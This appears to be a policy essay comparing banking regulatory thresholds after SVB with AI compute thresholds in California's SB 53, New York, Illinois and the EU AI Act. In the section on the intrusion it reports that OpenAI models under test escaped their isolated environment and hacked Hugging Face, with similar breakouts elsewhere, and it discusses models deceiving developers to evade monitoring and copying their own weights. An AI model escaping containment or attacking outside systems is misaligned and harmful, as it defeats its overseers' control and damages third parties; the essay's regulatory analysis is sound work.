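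The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Trouble With Bright Lines in Financial Regulation* uses SVB to argue that size is a poor guide to risk. It wrongly places the bank well below the thresholds, when SVB was more than twice the size at which Category IV began. The broader argument still has merit, because total assets don't show whether a bank's depositors are likely to withdraw their money at the same time.

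### The second review and the cuts to supervision

Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, had been asking for an independent review since June 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* justified a new review by saying that Fed staff had done the first one quickly and with a limited scope. The Fed hired a consulting firm, Starling, and Bowman announced the initial findings in September 2026 in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*.

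Starling found that supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022. Examiners thought doing nothing was safer for them personally than risking a wrong action, and they were unsure who had the authority to decide. Bowman said the tailoring mandate had not caused the delays. She also said Quarles was not to blame, because he had left before the vulnerabilities became most apparent.

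The two reviews agree on more than the political argument suggests. Barr's staff had also found supervisors who saw problems and waited, and had blamed the delays on unclear authority and the search for consensus. Bowman's view of the cause has some support, since David Beim had described a similar aversion to risk at the New York Fed in 2009, long before the tailoring rule. But her statement concerns delays in supervision and leaves open whether lighter rules allowed SVB to become so fragile. The defence of Quarles is weaker, because working habits can outlast the official who encouraged them, and supervisors dropped the technology memorandum in 2021.

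Both reviews came from interested parties. Barr had been in charge of supervision for the last eight months before SVB failed. Bowman had voted for the deregulation that her review cleared of blame, a fact noted in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. In June, Campbell (2026) had reported doubts about the second review, in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. After the findings appeared, Senator Elizabeth Warren called them "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history". Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, argued that decisions by the Federal Reserve's board had made the failure possible.

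Starling's conclusion about tailoring is hard to test because the Federal Reserve did not release the full report with the speech. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) says the preliminary findings mainly assess three earlier government reviews. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) traced the failure to SVB's concentrated customer base and uninsured deposits, its pursuit of growth without adequate controls, and its long-term securities.

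Bowman has cut the Federal Reserve's supervision division by about 30%. Examination teams must now send the division's leaders a monthly report on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. In November 2026 she called for faster action on risks (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman calls for faster action on bank supervision risks*, 2026) and cited the SVB review in testimony about the restructuring (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's March 2026 proposal for smaller steps in the capital surcharge would also soften some thresholds, but only for the most important banks, which did not include SVB.

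The monthly reports address the hesitation that both reviews found, since examiners can no longer withhold a doubt until they have more evidence. The staff cuts are harder to reconcile with SVB's history. Supervisors spent fewer hours on the bank in the years it grew fastest, and the larger team that took over in 2021 needed more than a year to correct its rating.

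## California's compute threshold and the Hugging Face intrusion

SVB could leave the stricter tier only after Congress changed the law, but AI models can drop below a compute threshold without any change in the law, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In July 2026, nearly seven months after the law took effect, two models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, mainly because of how the law defines an incident. In December, OpenAI's rival Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which casts doubt on the compute threshold itself.

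### Who is covered and what they must do

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page quotes the law's three main definitions. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

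Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53* adds that if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The public sees only an annual summary of the incident reports, without names. The law also bars developers from retaliating against staff who report catastrophic risks.

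Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. According to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025), these summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks the law or its own framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large tier.

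Most of this is principles-based regulation. Legislators chose the subjects that a framework must cover, and each developer decides which tests to run and what results would be unacceptable. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach, arguing that companies hold much of the technical expertise and that the law will produce evidence for later policy. The report also argues that government should be able to check what companies report. Several of its contributors have since taken jobs at AI companies or, in one case, at the California office that receives the incident reports.

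Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covered. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. SVB had similarly asked Congress for a higher threshold, but the AI companies got theirs before the bill became law.

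### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act also puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the act gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. An office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will oversee the law.

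Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state and is similar to one that California dropped. An audit could show whether a company follows its own framework, which readers can't tell from the published framework alone. But auditors also defer to others, as IndyMac's auditor did when it accepted backdated capital because the regulator had approved it.

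The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Britain's FSA made much the same argument for principles-based regulation. The speed of change is a good reason to let developers choose their own safety tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide which failures to report to the state, since officials need to know about failures to improve the rules.

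### The intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In late July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI's agents had been involved in a months-long breakout before the hack. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. OpenAI disclosed its own incident, though no rule required it to.

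California said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The text of the act, which the law firm Sidley has posted, explains why. Only four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
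- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition expressly includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and cases where a model evades its developer's control. Legislators therefore anticipated this kind of event, but set the harm threshold too high for the Hugging Face intrusion to count.

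OpenAI did lose control of its models, but nobody was reported hurt, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. Only the deception category is seriously arguable. It requires the models to have deceived OpenAI, and a model can escape a test environment without deceiving anyone. A lawyer could argue that the escape subverted OpenAI's controls and revealed a higher risk of catastrophe, but the state evidently did not think the category applied.

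The intrusion therefore fell outside the reporting duty because it did not meet the definition of an incident, whatever the models' training compute. If the two models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, they were also not frontier models under the law, which would have been a second reason to exclude them. OpenAI does not normally publish its models' training compute, and California's stated reason was the reporting threshold, so there is no good evidence that the compute threshold made a difference.

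Nor does it matter that the models were still under test, because the duty to report incidents applies to any frontier model, and the definition of a frontier model does not mention release. Only the transparency report has to wait for a model's release. Large developers' frameworks must also cover risks from internal use. An unreleased model that seriously injured someone after escaping could have triggered an incident report.

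Banking supervisors had the authority to question Northern Rock and Washington Mutual, and at Washington Mutual the examiners had recorded hundreds of answers. California had no comparable supervision of OpenAI. Under SB 53 the state mainly receives documents, and a company can have a long series of near misses without having to report any of them. A regulator that hears only about events causing death, injury or catastrophe will usually learn of a weakness too late to prevent the harm.

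### OpenAI's request and Wiener's response

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin calls it the first major AI company to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the act to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, with developers monitoring them for potential serious incidents. It proposed to define such incidents as behaviour that could get past an outside party's security and expose that party's confidential information. It also wanted cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around internal controls.

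The proposed definition would cover another intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, and the word "could" might extend it to failed attempts. But it might not cover a model that escaped onto the internet and did nothing to another company, or one that shut down a hospital's computers without reaching any confidential data. Regulators often close the gap that the last incident revealed, and the next incident may be different.

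Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have chosen SB 1047, Wiener's original and tougher bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. CSIS notes that SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers, auditors and companies that supply computing power. It would also have required developers to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. The Hugging Face intrusion fits this wording much better than SB 53's.

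Wiener's argument is strong on incident reporting but weaker on compute. SB 1047 started with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and added the condition that training cost more than $100 million. However, it would have let a state agency change the threshold starting in 2027 without a new law.

Newsom, who had vetoed the tougher bill, ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop new safety plans, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported. The resulting review appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that:

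- the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI companies;
- independent testers check models during training as well as before and after release;
- companies report more kinds of incident;
- the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

The call for wider incident reporting supports the view that the definition was the main obstacle in July. The call for standards covering all companies suggests that officials also want to reach developers below the current thresholds. The review would move California somewhat from principles towards rules and add the outside checking that SB 53 lacks. Two recently signed laws provide part of the system for this checking. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. Governor-elect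 Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. He added that outsiders had usually overestimated the company's training compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that many models had used "considerably less", and notes that the company later confirmed the figures included training after the initial run.

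The law still covers Anthropic despite the disclosure. A company remains a frontier developer once it has started training one model above the threshold, and a commenter on the same post thought Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded it. But several duties apply model by model. Developers must publish transparency reports only for frontier models and report only incidents that involve them. If a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations escaped and injured someone, SB 53 would not require a report, even though Anthropic is one of the companies the law was written for.

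Kaplan's explanation is that better methods have contributed more than extra compute to the recent growth in capabilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide an outside estimate of this effect. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, giving each model a capability and each test a difficulty on the same scale, so that a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. They could then estimate how much less compute developers needed each year to reach a given capability, and found that efficiency rose about sixfold a year. At that rate:

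compute needed after t years = 10^26 ÷ 6^t

After one year, a developer could match the capability of a model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 1.7 × 10^25. After two years, it would take about 2.8 × 10^24, a thirty-sixth of the compute that triggers the law.

The sixfold estimate may be too high. It depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute for the capability they got. Earlier research suggested a rate closer to threefold. The threshold still becomes outdated quickly at the lower rate:

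| Time since the threshold was set | Compute for the same capability, sixfold gain a year | Compute for the same capability, threefold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

President Biden had already used the threshold of 10^26 operations in an executive order of October 2023, more than two years before SB 53 took effect.

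In 2025 many people expected the opposite problem, that the threshold would cover a growing number of models. The law firm Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that more models could cross the threshold as computing improved and investment continued, which would bring more developers under the law. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. This may still happen. Companies can train their largest models with more compute while using better methods to build capable smaller ones, so a fixed threshold can cover more models every year and still miss some of the most capable.

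Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of the threshold. If legislators wanted to cover any model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall as efficiency rises. If they wanted to cover the leading models of the day, the threshold also has to account for growth in the largest training runs. SB 53 suggests the second purpose, because it directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Kaplan's figures show that the definition has already missed some of these models.

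### Is the threshold outdated or gamed?

A threshold is outdated when what it measures no longer tracks what regulators care about, even if nobody is trying to avoid it. It is gamed when firms change their behaviour to stay under lighter rules, as banks did when they bunched below $10 billion in assets. Lowering an outdated threshold can fix it for a time, but firms that are gaming a threshold may move below the new one.

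The evidence that California's threshold is outdated is fairly good. Kaplan had direct knowledge of the training runs, and Ho and colleagues, who studied other companies' models as well as Anthropic's, found rapid gains in efficiency. Neither source shows how quickly the threshold will drift further out of date.

There is no comparable evidence that Anthropic gamed the threshold. If it had been limiting its training to avoid the law, its models would probably have used just under 10^26 operations, as cautious banks stayed at $9.7 billion in assets. Models that used considerably less more likely reflect better methods or a wish to save money. The company has also proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, which a firm trying to escape the current one would be unlikely to do. It also had little to gain, since keeping one model under the threshold mostly spares it a transparency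 report and a duty to report rare disasters.

However, this is one company's evidence about itself. Nobody can yet run the tests that economists ran on banks, because AI companies release only a handful of leading models a year and rarely publish their training compute. To see whether models cluster below the threshold, researchers would need compute figures for many developers from before and after January 2026, and ideally from after a change in the threshold.

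Annual audits in Illinois, or the independent testing and shutdown powers that California is considering, could also increase developers' incentive to game the threshold. A convenient way to stay below it would be to shift compute out of the initial training run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that this run used to account for 90% to 99% of a model's total compute, but that developers now rely heavily on other techniques that regulators often leave out of the count. In distillation, for example, developers train a smaller model on a larger model's answers.

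A company could train a large model with 5 × 10^26 operations, keep it for internal use, then distil it into a new model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sell that one. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which covers part of the problem. But it does not clearly count the large model's compute towards the small one, because the small one is a new model, not a modified version of the large one. Companies already distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, so it would be very hard to prove that a company did so to avoid the law.

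Window dressing is much less of a worry, because a developer can't undo operations it has already used, whereas a bank can shrink its balance sheet for one day in December to report less. The closer parallel is with banks' internal models, because in both cases the regulator depends on a figure that the firm calculates and outsiders can't easily check. Kaplan, for example, said that public estimates had been too high.

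### Keeping the number up to date

SB 53's procedure for correcting the threshold is slow. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department stopped accepting public comments for its first review on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion and six months before Kaplan's disclosure. The department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature must then pass. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a one-year delay leaves the threshold six times too high.

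Anthropic's proposed 10^25 would not last long either. At a sixfold yearly gain, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for only about 15 months of progress. Lawmakers would have to keep cutting the threshold or choose one that updates automatically. Kumar and Manning examined one such option, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. It would rise with the largest runs, but it could still miss an efficient model as capable as much larger ones, and someone would have to know the size of the largest run.

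Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, might track capability more closely than compute does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace themselves partly by this measure. A more efficient training method lowers the loss without raising the compute, so the measure would capture some of the progress that SB 53 misses. But Kaplan, responding to Pachocki's proposal, points out that loss does not reflect the later reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems.

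### The case for a compute threshold

The drift is a good reason to revise the threshold, but a weaker reason to stop using compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute should be used only to identify potentially risky models, which regulators can then examine through notifications, tests and risk assessments. It also says that regulators should update the threshold and combine it with other measures. An initial filter should err on the low side, because later checks can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but nobody examines a dangerous model below it.

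Compute also has practical advantages under the law, which requires the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria, since a developer can estimate it in advance with simple arithmetic. Outsiders can't easily verify it today, though inspectors with access to a company's records could. Compute also remains a real constraint, and Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

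Small developers benefit most from the threshold. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Few universities or new companies can spend that on a single model. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argues that the law's value depends on covering only large companies at the frontier and on California updating its definition of that frontier. Small banks complained that compliance takes a larger share of their staff, and an AI company with 20 employees would have the same problem if it had to pay for independent testing at every stage. To avoid this, California's proposal to set baseline standards for all AI companies would need lighter duties for small ones.

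The same calculation gives a cost of about $14 million for 10^25 operations, which many start-ups could afford. A lower compute threshold therefore needs a second test, such as the $500 million revenue threshold that already defines large developers. A revenue test alone would be too broad, because it would cover every large retailer or bank that trained a modest model for its own use. Together, the two tests can cover efficient models from big AI companies without adding duties for smaller companies. They would still miss some risks, because revenue is a poor measure of a new AI company's size. A company that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold almost nothing would not count as large, however capable its models were.

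## The European Union's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act already uses the 10^25 FLOP threshold that Anthropic proposed for California, and has no revenue test. Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, and the developer can contest it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold. This makes the EU's boundary more flexible than California's, but only if officials can examine individual models. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers, gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and has about 40 people working on AI safety.

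### How the presumption works

The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It calls the companies that put these models on the EU market "providers". A model poses systemic risk under the Act if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*).

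A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold, or after learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask providers to estimate compute before a large training run begins, so the Commission may hear of a model long before its release. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

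A provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception, but it has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test scores showing that the model is less capable than the leading models. It can't argue that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The duties apply while the Commission decides.

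The Commission treats high-impact capabilities as a level that rises as the most advanced models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the leaders in 2023 and be far behind them now, which would give its provider a good case for rebutting the presumption that the model has such capabilities. Rebuttal therefore deals with models that the threshold covers unnecessarily, though officials must spend some time on each one.

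The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission accepted that such a model could pose systemic risk through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools or carry out long tasks. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the number of users. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

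As with the American power to designate nonbank financial firms, this one is useful only if officials will use it against companies that object.

The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to legislators. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 legal text.

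### The duties and the Code of Practice

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also write technical documentation, though some open-source models are exempt from this. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act leaves them to work out what "adequate" means, so this part of the Act is largely principles-based.

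The AI Office interprets "serious incident" more broadly than California does. The guidelines apply the term to serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the company. The Hugging Face intrusion would therefore have a good chance of counting, even though nobody was hurt. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the term covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one.

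A voluntary Code of Practice turns the general duties into specific measures, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a provider writes a safety framework, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and reports to the AI Office on each model. Officials can check those steps much more easily than whether a company has "mitigated" a risk. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

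Signing the Code brings benefits that resemble the FSA's regulatory dividend. The Commission says that signatories will benefit from "increased trust", that it will focus on whether they follow the Code, and that it may consider their commitments when it sets fines. Providers that don't sign must show that their own measures satisfy the law, and can expect more requests for information and access to their models.

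The EU's version is easier to defend than the FSA's because signing the Code doesn't reduce a company's legal duties, whereas the FSA lowered capital requirements for well-run firms. Officials can also reasonably ask more questions of a company whose methods are unfamiliar. The risk is that they start to treat a signature as evidence of safety, much as the FSA's supervisors were lenient with HBOS because the bank seemed open and cooperative.

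### What counts as training compute

Providers can estimate training compute from a model's parameters and training tokens, using the formula given earlier, or from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed, which is 10^15 operations a second per chip. The total is 10^4 × (2.59 × 10^6 seconds) × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

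As a general rule, the guidelines count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but they list several exclusions:

| Use of compute | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Initial training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (text or images made by a model), including samples later discarded | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
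| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

A provider's compute estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%. A provider could honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used 1.04 × 10^25, and so not notify the Commission. Providers must document their assumptions, but a company near the threshold has a reason to choose low ones, as banks did with their internal models.

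### Modified models

Many companies adapt models that others trained. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if it changes the original significantly. As a guide, this means using more than one-third of the original's training compute, or more than 1 × 10^25 FLOP if the original took 3 × 10^25. If the original posed systemic risk, the new model is presumed to pose it too, and the company must notify the Commission.

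The limit is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A fixed limit would catch a modest change to a large model and miss a thorough reworking of a small one.

A modifier that doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it uses a third of the general threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model above would therefore be a provider only if it didn't know the original compute and couldn't estimate it.

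The rule is also lenient toward anyone who modifies a very large model. If the original took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a modifier could use 9 × 10^25 without crossing the one-third line, although a new model trained with that much compute would be at nine times the general threshold. Compute is also a poor measure of some dangerous changes, since removing a model's safeguards may take very little of it. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a modifier who stays below it as a provider. The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications were likely to reach the limit and that it might change its approach.

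### Where the count is weakest

*Distillation* leaves the largest gap. Take a company that trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which uses 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The company then has this model write 1 trillion tokens of private training text, and trains a smaller model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens that include the new text. The count for the smaller model is:

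writing the text + training the smaller model = 4 × 10^23 + 3 × 10^24 = 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the threshold, although the smaller model gets some of its ability from a model well above the threshold. The Commission might still object if one company did both steps. The guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, and mention distillation as a technique that blurs where one model ends and another begins. The Commission would find it harder to object if a different company made the smaller model.

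The compute used to generate *synthetic data* counts only while the data is private. If the company published the text, the 4 × 10^23 FLOP would no longer count. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other material on the internet. Publishing the data would be a poor way to lower the count, because the reduction would be small and competitors would get the data.

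*Compute used when the model runs* does not count toward the threshold, because the Act counts only work done before deployment. Many models now give better answers when they reason for longer, and a developer can increase reasoning time without further training. Two models with the same training compute may therefore differ considerably in what they can do. The Act addresses this only through designation, which requires the Commission to notice the difference.

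There is no well-documented case of a developer using any of these methods to avoid the EU threshold. Companies distil models and use synthetic data for ordinary commercial reasons, as they did before the Act. A company that already has several models above 10^25 FLOP would gain little by keeping one more below it. A smaller developer whose best model would only just cross the threshold has a greater incentive to avoid it.

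The evidence is thin, though, because only providers above the threshold send notifications. To test whether models bunch just below it, the AI Office would also have to ask developers about those models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament call for the EU to build the capacity to verify compute figures, because the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

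### How many models will cross the threshold?

In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP, and two had used more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning forecast the totals for the end of 2028, with a 90% chance that each falls within the range given:

| Threshold | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California) | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

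They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This figure is an average of two growth rates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, which they weighted by judgement. They then assumed that developers would spend 40% of the total on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They divided this training compute between large and small models in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

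The number of models the Act covers could differ from the forecast. Some of the forecast models will never be sold in Europe, while companies that modify models could add to the number. The forecast also probably misses some smaller models, because its data cover only "notable" ones, such as those that are widely used or very expensive to train.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with 61 and 528 in its lower and higher scenarios for 2030. The two forecasts broadly agree, but this is weak confirmation because both use Epoch AI's database. Many of the database's figures are outside estimates. If these were too high, as Kaplan said the ones for Anthropic were, the forecasts for 10^26 may be too high as well. Such errors would matter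 less at the EU's lower threshold.

If 165 models came under the Act, the AI Office's present safety team would have about four models per staff member. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would cover fewer models, but would remove the presumption from most of the Claude models released in 2026. Keeping it at 10^25 brings in more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, though their providers can ask for an exemption. Keeping the lower threshold seems less harmful, provided the AI Office can handle the exemption requests quickly.

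### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, supports accepting that error. They argue that a compute threshold is mainly useful for showing regulators where large risks may arise and making companies investigate those risks. Tests of the model should then largely determine which safeguards it needs. A regulator could require some safeguards from the start as a precaution, as long as it can remove them if they prove unnecessary.

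Test results and user numbers may track risk better than compute does, but developers can't get either before they train the model. Heim and Koessler would add them later, using test results to identify the most capable models and user numbers to identify the most widely used.

They judged the AI Act largely consistent with this approach. That is fair because most of the extra duties require a provider to investigate and report. But the duty to protect the model against theft applies as soon as the model is classified, so the threshold does more than select models for a closer look.

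Their argument about avoidance is less convincing. They say compute is hard to game because a developer that uses less generally gets a less capable model. This holds for a given training method, but distillation changes the method. They also wanted regulators to count only the initial training run, since later training usually added about 1% to the total and at most 14% in the cases they knew of. Developers have since relied much more on later training, so the Commission's broader count now looks better.

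### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order changes, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and newer models will probably have replaced many of them by then.

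The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, did not delay any of this, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category defined by use, such as hiring or credit scoring. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more work by extending its oversight to certain systems built on general-purpose models, as Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) explains.

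Philipp Paech, a scholar of financial law, sees such postponements as a repeat of finance's mistakes. In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, he criticises governments for simplifying rules before testing them. This criticism applies more to the high-risk rules than to the systemic-risk duties, which kept their timetable. His other main point, that regulators can't act on risks they can't see, applies to both.

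The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

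*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their security practices in response. Uuk says the Commission is still gathering information. It has so far followed the first half of Black's advice, which is to negotiate before imposing sanctions. This restraint is defensible while the Commission is still learning what happened.

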